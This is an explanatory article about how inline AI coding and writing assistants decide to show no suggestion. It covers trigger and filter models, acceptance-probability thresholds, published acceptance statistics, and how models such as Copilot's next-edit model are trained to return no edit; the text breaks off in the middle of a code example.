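# Silent abstention in inline AI assistants: how tools decide to show nothing, and how users read it

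## What happens when an inline assistant shows nothing

An inline assistant offers or makes changes in the text or code a person is writing, without waiting for a request each time. Examples include code completion, predictive text, autocorrect and spelling checkers. For much of a working day these tools show nothing, and the screen looks the same to the user whatever the reason. The tool may have had an answer and withheld it without any sign to the user, which is called silent abstention. It may also have had no answer, or not been running at all.

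Code completion is the type of inline assistant with the most published engineering detail. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, GitHub Copilot shows suggestions at the cursor in dimmed grey, known as ghost text. The programmer can accept a suggestion with Tab, dismiss it with Escape or type past it. Copilot also makes next edit suggestions, which are changes to existing code, at the cursor or elsewhere, that it predicts from recent edits. In an example from the VS Code documentation, a programmer adds a parameter to a function and then sees a proposed update to the code that uses it.

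Predictive text does a similar job for ordinary writing. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text* explains that an iPhone offers words and phrases the writer would probably type next. The iPhone can also show them in the line itself as grey text, which the writer accepts by pressing the space bar, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off inline text predictions*. The same keyboard's autocorrect replaces a misspelled word automatically and briefly underlines the replacement so that the writer can change it. The spelling checker in Microsoft Office only draws a red squiggly line under a suspect word and leaves the correction to the writer.

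### Suggesters and checkers

The difference between suggesters and checkers matters most when an inline assistant shows nothing. Suggesters, such as code completion and predictive text, propose new text, while checkers, such as spelling checkers, mark or correct faults in existing text.

*Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (Lehmann and Buschek, 2020) describes autocompletion as a system that extends a person's partial input and lets them choose an extension or ignore them all. If the system offers nothing, the input stays unchanged, and the lack of a suggestion doesn't indicate whether the input is good. With a spelling checker, however, a word without a red underline looks as if it has passed the check, so an unflagged error looks the same as a correctly spelled word.

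Microsoft's *Check spelling and grammar in Office* warns that if errors are not marked, automatic checking might be off. Word can also hide spelling errors in a single document, so the same misspelling may be underlined in red in one document and unmarked in another. Word for Mac displays a message when a full check is complete, but not when it checks during typing. In Excel for Mac, the spelling dialog does not open if the program detects no errors, even when the user requests a check.

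Autocorrect has to detect a misspelled word and then find a replacement, so an unchanged word could mean that the spelling was fine or that the tool had no replacement to offer.

In code, the boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* (2020) cites a study in which Dart programmers often used completion as a quick check that their code was correct. For them, a missing completion was presumably a warning, whereas a missing red line suggests that nothing is wrong. Next edit suggestions also blur the boundary, because they fix mistakes as well as extend code. They can correct a mistyped keyword or a comparison with the wrong logical operator, and a programmer who has seen Copilot catch a few such mistakes might start to assume that it has checked any function it leaves unchanged. That is conjecture, and there is little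 direct evidence of how users interpret missing suggestions in code completion.

When an inline assistant shows no ghost text, the user gets no cue to look elsewhere. A chatbot that declines to answer at least leaves a message. Anthropic's guidelines for its chatbot Claude give the example of an airline that has instructed its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. They compare the assistant to a new employee under the same instruction, who would tell a customer that they can't discuss it. The customer would then know to look elsewhere.

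### One pause in typing

In a beginners' exercise in the VS Code documentation, the learner writes a comment asking for the sum of the numbers in an array, adds an empty function beneath it, puts the cursor between the braces, presses Enter and pauses for a suggestion. Many steps must succeed before the suggestion appears in grey text. The steps below come from several products, and any one product may omit some or follow a different order.

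An inline assistant first has to detect a pause in typing. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), which describes Meta's completion tool CodeCompose, reports a threshold of 20 milliseconds without a keystroke; the tool sends no new request after a shorter gap. Some tools then run a trigger model, a small classifier that determines whether to request a suggestion from the language model. If the classifier's output is no, the tool doesn't call the language model and the line stays blank.

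VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) lists the shortcuts the extension tries next. It checks whether the programmer is typing text that matches an earlier suggestion, then whether a stored suggestion fits, then whether it can reuse a request still running from the previous keystroke. Only if all three checks fail does it assemble a prompt from the current file, other open files and the workspace, and call the model.

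The programmer may keep typing while the model prepares an answer. According to literature cited in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE*, completion results must arrive within 100 milliseconds to seem instantaneous. Suppose the model is preparing an answer that begins with `return`, and the programmer meanwhile types `let total`. The answer is now stale because it no longer fits the characters before the cursor, so the editor has nothing sensible to display.

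An answer that arrives in time may still be empty. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a model that can return a no-edit output, an empty string meaning that it suggests no changes. On one benchmark of recorded editing situations, 47.10% of the model's responses contained no edit, though the teams curated those situations and the figure does not describe live traffic.

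A real suggestion goes on to post-processing. The plugin that the editor maker JetBrains describes in *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) removes suggestions with unresolved references, mismatched types or the wrong number of arguments. It also holds back any suggestion whose correctness it cannot determine, so it can hide good code. Some products add a filter model, a small classifier used to decide whether to display a generated suggestion. The one in JetBrains' *AI Code Completion Less Is More* (2025) is 2.5 megabytes and runs on the user's machine in one or two milliseconds.

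A content rule can block suggestions regardless of how useful they would be. If a company has excluded a file from Copilot, its programmers get no inline suggestions there, according to GitHub's troubleshooting guide.

The editor can still delay or withhold a suggestion at the last step, display. VS Code waits 200 milliseconds before it shows a stored suggestion, because one that appears too fast can interrupt typing. It also stops ghost text that the programmer has ignored from returning as a next edit suggestion. The Microsoft teams tested this rule in an A/B experiment, a live test that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.40%, with no statistically significant change in accepted ones. Users seem to have lost little from the rule, although the margin of error on acceptances, about six percentage points either way, allows for a modest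 loss.

### Causes outside the system's judgement

Everything so far assumes a tool that is switched on, connected and paid for. When the learner's function stays empty, the VS Code documentation recommends requesting a suggestion by hand and then, if the line is still blank, working through a checklist. That list, in VS Code's *GitHub Copilot frequently asked questions*, has little to do with code. Together with the other help pages it yields these causes:

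- Someone has switched suggestions off, for every language or just for the one in use, or has snoozed them. Each press of the snooze button adds five minutes.
- The connection has failed, or a firewall is blocking it. On a metered connection Copilot starts no new automatic requests, although a manual request still works.
- The subscription has expired, or the editor cannot detect it because the user has signed in with a different account.
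- A user on the free plan has used up the month's allowance of suggestions.
- The Copilot extension is so old that it can no longer communicate with GitHub's servers.

Some causes of a missing suggestion leave a trace. A failed connection can raise an error message, and an excluded file puts a diagonal line through the Copilot icon in the status bar, with a tooltip that identifies the responsible setting. A dashboard shows how much of the monthly allowance has been used. But an expired licence, a stale answer, a no-edit output and a filtered suggestion all look the same at the cursor. Requesting a suggestion manually doesn't identify the cause either, since a second blank may be another empty answer. The last step in VS Code's checklist is to look at the logs.

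### How often nothing appears

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of model calls in JetBrains editors' completion service lead to a displayed suggestion, and that users accept only 31% of the suggestions they see. Of every 100 model calls, therefore, about 69 display nothing, 21 produce a suggestion that the user cancels or ignores, and 10 end in an acceptance.

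The second percentage is the acceptance rate, which is accepted suggestions divided by displayed suggestions. It is close to the 27.5% that de Moor and colleagues cite for GitHub Copilot in 2022. Their own evaluation data also support the combined figure. Across four programming languages, with between 4,200 and 12,500 users each, they count 8.7 to 11.5 unaccepted generations for every accepted one, or 8 to 10 acceptances per 100 generations.

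The paper does not break the 69 down by cause, but it mentions completions that no longer match the characters before the cursor by the time the model has produced them, so the 69 should not all be read as deliberate decisions to show nothing. In those cases the programmer was busy typing and may not have noticed that nothing appeared. The funnel also starts at the model call, so it leaves out every pause at which the software made no call. De Moor and colleagues treat the 69 mainly as waste. They estimate that JetBrains could in theory skip two-thirds of its calls without affecting what users experience, and close to 90% without losing an accepted completion, if it knew in advance which calls to skip.

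### Four possible outcomes

Whether a given silence was a good one depends on what the user would have made of the suggestion.

| | The tool shows the suggestion | The tool shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The user would accept it** | Useful suggestion | Missed suggestion |
| **The user would not want it** | Interruption | Correct silence |

Showing nothing is correct silence if the user would not have wanted the suggestion, and a missed suggestion if the user would have accepted it. For a checker, the top row of the table covers real faults and the bottom row covers sound text, so the top right cell is an unflagged error and the bottom left is a false alarm.

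Researchers on proactive agents, AI systems that offer help without a request, score the same two kinds of mistake. *Proactive Agent* (2024) counts a false alarm when the agent proposes a task and the user needs none. *ProEvent* (2026) also scores the opposite mistake. Its false detection rate is the share of moments when the agent acts but shouldn't, and its missed need rate is the share when it does nothing but should act. Calculating these rates requires knowing the right action at each moment, which ProEvent's test data specify.

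In daily use, an inline assistant has no record of whether users would have wanted the suggestions it withheld. The acceptance rate covers only the left column of the table, where people see a suggestion and press Tab, press Escape or keep typing. It therefore cannot distinguish a tool that withholds only bad suggestions from one that also withholds many its users would have wanted, which is the information missing from the right column. The Microsoft teams partly address this by replaying past situations in which a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, and counting how often a new model proposes nothing. They regard abstaining as probably desirable where the user had rejected the suggestion, and probably less so where the user had accepted it.

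Users sometimes report missed suggestions. When the Microsoft teams surveyed people using the new model in an internal trial, 16 answered a free-text question about problems and improvements. Two complained of patchy coverage, including missing suggestions where the next edit seemed obvious. The questionnaire did not measure quality, delay and rendering separately, so it is unclear from their answers whether the model returned nothing, returned a suggestion too late, or returned one that the editor failed to display.

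## Filters that predict whether a suggestion will be accepted

Filters usually estimate the probability that the user will accept a suggestion and show it only if that probability is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how long a suggestion takes to read and how much typing an accepted one saves.

### The display threshold

Suppose that reading a suggestion takes c seconds and that accepting it saves b seconds of typing. The programmer pays the reading cost every time ghost text appears, but gets the saving only by accepting, which happens with probability p. On average, displaying the suggestion therefore gains

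p × b − c seconds,

which is positive only when p is greater than c/b. If reading takes 3 seconds and an accepted suggestion saves 12, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then gains 1.8 seconds on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 1.8 seconds.

A tool that follows this rule perfectly will still hide some suggestions the user would have accepted. If 100 suggestions each have a 20% chance of acceptance, the user would accept about 20 of them. Hiding all 100 is still the better policy, because it saves 300 seconds of reading and adds about 20 × 12 = 240 seconds of typing.

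The threshold also varies between suggestions. Ten lines that take 6 seconds to read and 60 to type are worth showing if the probability of acceptance is above 10%. A closing bracket that takes half a second to notice and half a second to type is never worth showing.

The idea of weighing automated help by its expected utility goes back at least to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that analysed the email a person had open and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. Horvitz gave a utility to each combination of help given or withheld and help wanted or unwanted. Acting and doing nothing have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants help is L/(G + L), where G is the user's gain from wanted help and L is their loss from unwanted help. In the typing example, a wanted suggestion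 saves 12 − 3 = 9 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 3, so the probability is 3/12, or 25% again.

Horvitz also pointed out that the threshold should depend on the user's circumstances. It should rise when the user is concentrating hard on another task, because unwanted help then does more harm, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't arrive. At intermediate probabilities, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. Ghost text is arguably a similar kind of question, since it changes nothing until the user presses Tab, but the user still has to read it.

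### Conditional suggestion display from human feedback

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied this reasoning to GitHub Copilot. Their method, conditional suggestion display from human feedback, starts from a fuller account of where a programmer's time goes. A programmer who sees a suggestion first spends time verifying it. If they accept it, they may then have to edit it, and if they reject it, they have to write the code themselves. In expected times, this comes to

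time if shown = verifying + P(accept) × editing + P(reject) × writing.

If Copilot shows nothing, the programmer simply writes the code. The utility of a suggestion is that writing time, minus the time if shown, minus the latency, meaning the time Copilot takes to produce the suggestion. Latency counts only when the programmer stops and waits for it. Setting the utility to zero and solving for the probability of acceptance gives the threshold:

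P* = (verifying + latency) / (writing − editing).

The threshold is again c/b, but c now includes the time spent waiting for the suggestion, and the time spent editing it after acceptance is subtracted from b. If the code takes 15 seconds to write, and the suggestion takes 3 seconds to verify and 3 seconds to edit once accepted, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. A one-second wait for the suggestion to appear raises the threshold to 4/12, or 33%.

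The derivation assumes that a rejected suggestion does not speed up the writing that follows, which is doubtful. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, give the example of a suggestion with the wrong arguments that still reminds the programmer which function to call. If rejected suggestions often help like this, the true threshold is lower than the one the formula gives.

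A larger practical problem is that nobody can measure most of the terms. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict verification time, their best model explained only 13% of the variation, which is little better than guessing the median every time. They therefore estimate only the probability of acceptance, and use two models to do it. At each pause in typing, the method works like this:

1. The first model estimates the probability of acceptance before any suggestion exists. Its inputs are the code in the prompt and records of the session, such as the programmer's last five actions.
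2. If this estimate is decisive, the system acts on it at once. The test for decisiveness is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 1 bit for an estimate of 50% and falls to about 0.29 bits for an estimate of 5%. When the estimate is both decisive and low, Copilot never generates the suggestion.
3. If the estimate is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion. A second model then makes a new estimate that also takes account of the suggestion itself, including its length and Copilot's own confidence in it.
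4. The editor displays the suggestion if the second estimate is above a threshold.

The filter has three thresholds, one for entropy and one for each of the two models' estimates of acceptance. The designer decides what share of the hidden suggestions must be ones that programmers would have rejected, say 95%. A search over held-out data then finds the combination of thresholds that hides the most suggestions while meeting that requirement. This procedure doesn't use measurements of programmers' time.

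The designer can also set how often the first model decides alone. Letting it decide more often saves more computing but leads to worse decisions, because it works without the suggestion, which carries much of the useful information. With the suggestion as an input, a model ranked a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one about 80% of the time, compared with 63% without it and 50% for random guessing.

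The test of the method is now dated because it used a 2022 version of Copilot. It replayed two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python, covering about 168,000 displayed suggestions. The method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. Programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, so that is how often hiding suggestions at random would have been right. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 253, including about 13 of the 225 that programmers accepted, a loss of 6% of acceptances. Copilot could also have avoided generating 13% of suggestions altogether.

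A more aggressive setting would have hidden 53% of suggestions, 91% of which programmers had rejected. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, a figure they expected to be too high. The rate works out to 38%, because the filter would have hidden a fifth of the acceptances and the researchers' formula removes only 4.6%. Of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted (8.7% of 529), leaving 179 acceptances among 471 displayed suggestions.

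GitHub put a minimal version of the method into Copilot after the researchers presented their early results. The product and its models have changed so much since then that the percentages are of little use for judging Copilot today.

### Why acceptance alone favours short suggestions

A team with a model of acceptance could also use it to choose among candidate suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues warn against this because it would tend to favor shorter suggestions, since the start of a suggestion is always at least as likely to be right as the whole.

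Suppose an assistant can suggest either `return` or `return np.mean(x)`. The single word might have a 90% chance of acceptance, save 1 second if accepted and take half a second to read, for an average gain of 0.4 seconds. The full line might have a 50% chance, save 12 seconds if accepted and take 3 to read, for an average gain of 3 seconds. A system that ranks by chance of acceptance alone would pick `return`, even though the full line saves more time on average.

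To test for this bias, they took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible length, so every candidate was correct as far as it went. A model trained on Copilot acceptances then scored the candidates. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the top-scoring candidates were spread almost evenly in length from very short to complete. When the prompt also contained the first one to three lines of the solution, the top-scoring candidate for more than 60 problems covered no more than a fifth of the solution. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, the smallest unit of text a language model produces. Some of this bias may come from the training data, since Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions.

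Filters that apply the same acceptance threshold to every suggestion can also hide ones worth showing. For example, a general threshold of 25% would hide a ten-line suggestion with a 15% chance of acceptance, even though weighing that suggestion's benefits against its drawbacks would justify a threshold of 10%.

### From early rejection to trigger and filter models

Some filters use only the code. *Don't Complete It!* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022) proposes early rejection, which stops hopeless requests before they reach the language model. The researchers first cut 383 Java functions at random points and asked Copilot to continue them. Two of them compared the results with the original code and judged 200 completions unhelpful. In most of those cases, the code before the cursor contained too little information. In 155 nothing showed what the programmer was trying to do, in 94 the names were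 meaningless, and 180 depended on code specific to the project (many prompts had more than one of these problems). A better model can't guess an intention that the programmer has not expressed. Missing project code is presumably less of a problem in tools that now send other project files with the prompt.

The researchers then trained small models to predict, from the prompt alone, how closely a completion would match the code the original programmer wrote. The best was a transformer, the kind of neural network that large language models also use. It took about 5 milliseconds per request, while the completion models in the test took 1.7 to 3.9 seconds.

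When Sun and colleagues' filter rejected the 20% of requests with the lowest scores, at best 97.4% of the blocked requests would have produced an unacceptable completion. This precision averaged 95.1% across two programming languages and two completion models, compared with 72.6% for random rejection. The best result comes from a small sample, with roughly 74 correct rejections out of 76. Two of the researchers also judged which completions were acceptable while looking at the correct answer, so the test measured whether the code was predictable, not whether a working programmer wanted help. The filter does not abstain silently, because it notifies the user about each blocked request and lets them send it anyway.

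Even when code is predictable, a good suggestion can come at a bad moment. De Moor and colleagues, then at Delft University of Technology, tried to account for both the code and the timing by combining the code with telemetry, the editor's record of what the user is doing. Their training data came from a completion plugin called Code4Me. They counted a suggestion as wanted if the user accepted it. They also counted any suggestion the user had requested by hand, even if the user then rejected it, since someone who asks for a suggestion presumably wants to see one.

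A simple logistic regression model that used only telemetry (the time since the last completion, file length, cursor position and programming language) identified 1.4% of the automatic suggestions that users went on to reject. Adding a few features of the text, such as the last character before the cursor, raised this to about 65%. A small transformer that used the surrounding code reached 73%. Adding telemetry to the transformer raised its average accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7%, which is within the margin of error. In a two-week trial with 34 developers, this combined filter blocked 34% of requests, and the acceptance rate was 1.44%, compared with 1.42% without a filter. Each group had only about 200 acceptances, so the trial was too small to support firm conclusions.

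That study had limited telemetry, but JetBrains has far more. The trigger model that de Moor and colleagues described in 2026 uses 120 features, including the user's typing speed. The filter model uses a few hundred more, which describe the collected context, the language model's run and the completion itself. Both are gradient-boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

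The JetBrains team compared these with a 100-million-parameter transformer that used both code and telemetry. They trained both kinds of model on about 70,000 generations from 126 of the company's own users writing Kotlin, and tested them on 28,000 generations from 98 other users. They allowed each model to wrongly block 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of accepted suggestions, and measured its performance at each level.

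The transformer prevented more generations and lost less accepted code at some settings, but the trees did more to raise the acceptance rate and reduce cancellations, where a user actively dismisses a suggestion. JetBrains is adopting the trees, largely because the team could not guarantee that a transformer would run fast enough on every customer's computer, and because a transformer trained on customers' code might memorise some of it.

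In the offline results for PHP, it was sometimes better to let the trigger model do more of the blocking, even though the filter model should be more accurate because it can use the suggestion itself. The team says this may be because the filter had much less training data. To collect data for a new filter, JetBrains has to switch off the old one, because users can't react to the suggestions it hides. This makes the product noticeably worse, so the team can't do it for long. In later live experiments, both models raised the acceptance rate.

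### What the filters learn

A filter can accurately predict whether a suggestion will be accepted without using any information about the suggestion itself. The clearest example is in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. The study's model predicted acceptance or rejection correctly 97.3% of the time. Developers rejected roughly 90% of suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been about 90% accurate, but the model's improvement over that is still large.

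The model has twelve inputs. Seven are averages or totals for the developer over the previous week, four are the same kind of figure for the project, and the last is the editor version. None describes the suggestion itself or the code at the cursor. Removing the editor version lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and removing the developer's past acceptance ratio lowered it by 6.5. Removing any other single input lowered it by at most 2.4 points. The company told Jiang and colleagues that newer editor versions tend to come with newer versions of the completion model, so the editor version may be a proxy for the quality of suggestions at the time.

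In effect, the model predicts which developers are currently accepting suggestions, and with which release of the product. Most of its inputs would barely change over an afternoon, so it would presumably make much the same prediction for a good suggestion as for a bad one shown to the same developer. Used as a filter, it would come close to turning completion on for some developers and off for others. It still did far better than the company's existing filter, which would have blocked 85% of the suggestions that developers accepted. That comparison may be unfair to the existing filter if the records contain only suggestions that it had let through.

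*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a trigger model that uses typing speed, pauses, file switching, undo commands and similar behaviour, but never reads the code. It blocks a request when the estimated chance of acceptance is 10% or less. Past behaviour was again the strongest signal. The most influential input was the share of recent suggestions that the developer had accepted, which Al Awad and colleagues describe as a momentum effect. Fast, unbroken typing and frequent use of help functions and automatic fixes each made acceptance less likely.

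After Al Awad and colleagues switched the filter on in their research centre, it blocked 35% of requests and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Blocking unwanted suggestions can't account for all of that rise. If developers had wanted the same share of suggestions as before, the 2,190 requests in the second period would have led to about 403 acceptances (18.4%). Even a perfect filter, which blocked none of those 403, would have raised the acceptance rate only to 28% of the 1,422 suggestions displayed. The developers actually accepted 486. Perhaps the nine active developers had grown used to the plugin, moved on to different work, or paid more attention once fewer suggestions appeared. Without a randomly assigned comparison group, there is no way to tell whether any of these explains the difference.

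Research teams measure filters in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The table uses the same measures for five offline tests. Some of the figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the published ones. The figures for the Delft filter cover only automatic suggestions.

| Filter | Rejected overall | Hidden by the filter | Rejected among those hidden | Acceptances lost |
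|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (average) | 73% | 20% | 95% | 4% |
| Mozannar and colleagues | 78% | 25% | 95% | 6% |
| Al Awad and colleagues | 82% | 35% | 98% | 4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 90% | 90% | 99% | 14% |
| de Moor and colleagues (Delft) | 97% | 70% | 99% | 22% |

Every filter's reassuring result in the fourth column depends heavily on the first column of figures. Users of the Delft plugin rejected 97% of automatic suggestions, so a filter that hid suggestions at random would also have been right 97% of the time. The last column is more informative about silence because it gives the share of wanted suggestions that each filter hid, which was more than a fifth for the Delft filter.

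All of these figures also depend on what counts as a rejection. Al Awad and colleagues record one after 30 seconds of inactivity, and JetBrains treats an ignored suggestion the same as one the user dismisses with Escape. If a programmer looked away or never noticed the grey text, the filter's training data therefore still marks the suggestion as unwanted. Mozannar and colleagues found that their model gave very low scores to suggestions of a single bracket or colon, and they suspect that programmers had not noticed them. In an earlier study, they asked 21 programmers to label what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or checking documentation. With those labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. Acceptance depends a great deal on what the programmer is thinking, and past acceptances may be a strong predictor partly because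 they give a rough indication of this.

### Users who reject a lot

If the filter bases its predictions on past acceptances, a user who has rejected many suggestions will see fewer of them, and so will have fewer chances to accept one and change the pattern.

A filter that relied only on a user's past acceptance ratio could keep hiding suggestions the user would now accept. Suppose a programmer accepts 2 of 20 suggestions while working on an unfamiliar build script in the morning, then turns to routine tests in the afternoon, where they would accept 4 in 10. The filter would put every afternoon suggestion at 10%, below a threshold of 25%, and hide them all. With no new acceptances, the ratio would stay at 10%. Real filters have other inputs, which should soften the effect, and they calculate the ratio over a limited period. Al Awad and colleagues use a single session, while Jiang and colleagues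 use the past seven days. The filter by Sun and colleagues uses only the code as input, so it can't have this problem.

A run of rejections usually does help predict whether the next suggestion will be accepted, which supports using these filters. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions and is unlikely to want the next one, so hiding it would most likely be correct. Al Awad and colleagues' filter relies heavily on recent acceptances, and in the offline test it hid only 3.5% of accepted suggestions.

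That defence is weaker than it looks, because the suggestions in the offline test dated from before the filter was in use. The filter had not yet affected anyone's history, so the test could not have detected the problem. An average loss of 3.5% could also fall almost entirely on a few people who rarely accept anything. The objection therefore remains plausible but untested, and it is most serious for filters that give the most weight to a user's history.

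One of Horvitz's principles is that users should be able to call up a service directly when the system wrongly stays inactive, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that overrides the filter. If developers count manual requests as a sign of interest, as the Delft team did, each use of the shortcut helps correct the next version of the filter. But a shortcut only helps people who suspect that the tool has hidden a suggestion. A tool could instead show a small random sample of the suggestions it would normally hide, though this would interrupt users slightly more often.

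The issue is likely to matter more as filters become more personal. The JetBrains team reviewed their models' errors and found that acceptance often depended on individual taste, and de Moor and colleagues now regard personalisation as the easiest remaining improvement. A filter tuned to each user would probably make fewer mistakes on average, but it would depend more on that user's past rejections.

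## Models trained to return no edit

GitHub trained its first model for next edit suggestions on the company's own pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. According to GitHub, the model was too cautious, tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the user was typing, and often proposed nothing. In those cases the model itself returned no edit, rather than a separate filter hiding its suggestions. The model performed worse than a language model with no special training.

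The pull requests contained almost no examples in which the right action was to leave the code alone, yet the model trained on them didn't edit all the time. GitHub doesn't explain why, but other gaps in the data suggest a reason. A pull request shows the code before and after a change, usually complete in both versions, but omits half-typed lines, abandoned attempts and the order of the steps in between. The training data would therefore rarely include edits to unfinished lines like `if user.is_ac`, which are common in an editor.

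A model may return code unchanged when the situation is unlike those in its training data. GitHub's later next edit model rewrote a few lines around the cursor, and most of such a rewrite repeats existing code. If the first model worked the same way, it learned to copy from its ordinary training examples. No-edit examples would have taught it when to suggest nothing. Without them, it probably suggested nothing when code was unfamiliar, whether or not the programmer wanted help.

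A similar shortage of training examples later produced the opposite fault, too many suggestions. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe a Copilot model that only predicts where in a file the next edit should happen. They replayed recorded editing sessions and turned every cursor movement into a training example, so examples of jumping to another line far outnumbered examples of staying put. This imbalance presumably trained the model to jump when it was unsure. In internal trials, it suggested jumps so often that even the sensible ones became distracting.

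### From a filter to a reward

Cursor decided against a separate filter for Tab, the completion feature in its AI code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes the filter that an outside researcher found in Copilot in 2022. It used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and it skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. The Tab model already had a much richer internal representation of the code, and Cursor wanted to use that to decide when to suggest nothing.

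Cursor therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

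Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%, the same threshold as in the previous section's typing example. For any other threshold t, the scores would be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of p, because training rewards it for showing suggestions only when p is above the threshold. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, which should reduce the bias towards short suggestions that a fixed acceptance threshold creates.

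The scores come from live users. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the results every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them.

This scheme scores silence as 0 whether or not the user wanted help. As with a filter, users' reactions therefore can't show which silences were mistakes.

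Moving the decision into the model has some disadvantages. The language model has to run even when it returns no edit, whereas a trigger model can avoid the call entirely. The product team also loses the hidden suggestions that a filter would leave for them to examine later. Changing a trained model's behavior usually requires more training, while a team can change a filter's threshold by editing one number.

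### Where no-edit examples come from

Recorded edits show what programmers did next, so a team has to decide which situations count as examples of wanting no suggestion. In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) left such situations out. They kept only public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) with at least two short additions close together. A language model then checked whether the last addition followed logically from the earlier ones and rejected 744 of 3,955 commits, including one where a programmer had raised a version number and then changed an email address.

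The remaining 3,211 examples always contain a next edit, so they don't train a model to return nothing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a pause in typing doesn't always mean the user is about to make a related edit, and they leave it to future work to let the model abstain when its confidence is low.

*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, also used a language model to check whether each recorded edit followed from the ones before it. When an edit didn't follow, *NES* kept the context but replaced the programmer's edit with an instruction to leave the code unchanged. Suppose a programmer adds a parameter to a function and then corrects a spelling mistake in an unrelated comment. Lu and colleagues' method would discard this pair of edits, while *NES* would use it to train the model to suggest nothing after the first edit.

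This method easily produces many no-edit examples, but the label means only that the edit was hard to predict from the programmer's history. The programmer did change the code and might have welcomed the spelling correction as a suggestion. A model trained on enough of these examples could learn to ignore visible mistakes unrelated to the user's recent edits.

Duvvur and colleagues added clearer examples, in which the programmer was halfway through typing a name and a jump to another line would make no sense. After retraining, the model was better at choosing where to jump and at suggesting no jump when none was needed.

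### The Copilot reward tree

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* is the most detailed public account of training a model to abstain. It describes a single model that handles completion, nearby edits and distant edits. The model first learned to imitate a reference answer for each situation, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each situation, a grader passed or failed each one, and training made the passing answers more likely.

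The reference answer was empty in 45% of the 17,454 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. The Microsoft teams also tried shares of about 50% and 35%, but don't report separate results for each. In the first phase of reinforcement learning, only 20.9% of the 65,914 examples had an empty reference answer. These included 5,705 labelled as situations where no edit was desired and 2,347 where the programmer's intention was unclear.

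The lower share doesn't mean the teams wanted the model to suggest edits more often. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies the reference answers, so the share of empty ones directly affects how often it returns nothing. In reinforcement learning, the grader has more influence because it can pass an empty answer even when the reference contains an edit. The teams also excluded from each update any situation where all eight answers passed or too few did, since these teach the model little. Easy cases where no edit is needed therefore stop affecting the model once it has learned to return nothing for them.

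The teams also filtered the training examples for quality, using a language model as a judge. For edits, the criteria included correctness, necessity and fit with the programmer's recent changes. Examples with no edit went through a separate filter, because they contain no code to check and the judge has to assess whether the situation called for an edit. The teams found that leniency towards abstention in ambiguous cases produced models that performed better in live use. They give no figures and no experiment that isolates the effect, so the finding is best read as practical experience.

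The grader used in reinforcement learning applies the same leniency through a decision tree:

1. If the reference answer is empty, an empty answer scores 1 and any edit scores 0.
2. If the reference contains an edit and the model returns nothing, a judge rates the decision to abstain from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more passes.
3. If the reference and the model's answer both contain edits, a judge rates the model's edit from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.8 or more passes.

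An edit that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0. The judge treats the reference edit as an example of a good answer, so a different edit can also pass. An edit can also fail under fixed rules regardless of its rating, for instance if it stops previously compiling code from compiling.

Suppose a programmer has just added `discount` to the first line of this function:

```python
def total(prices, discount):
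    return sum(prices)
```

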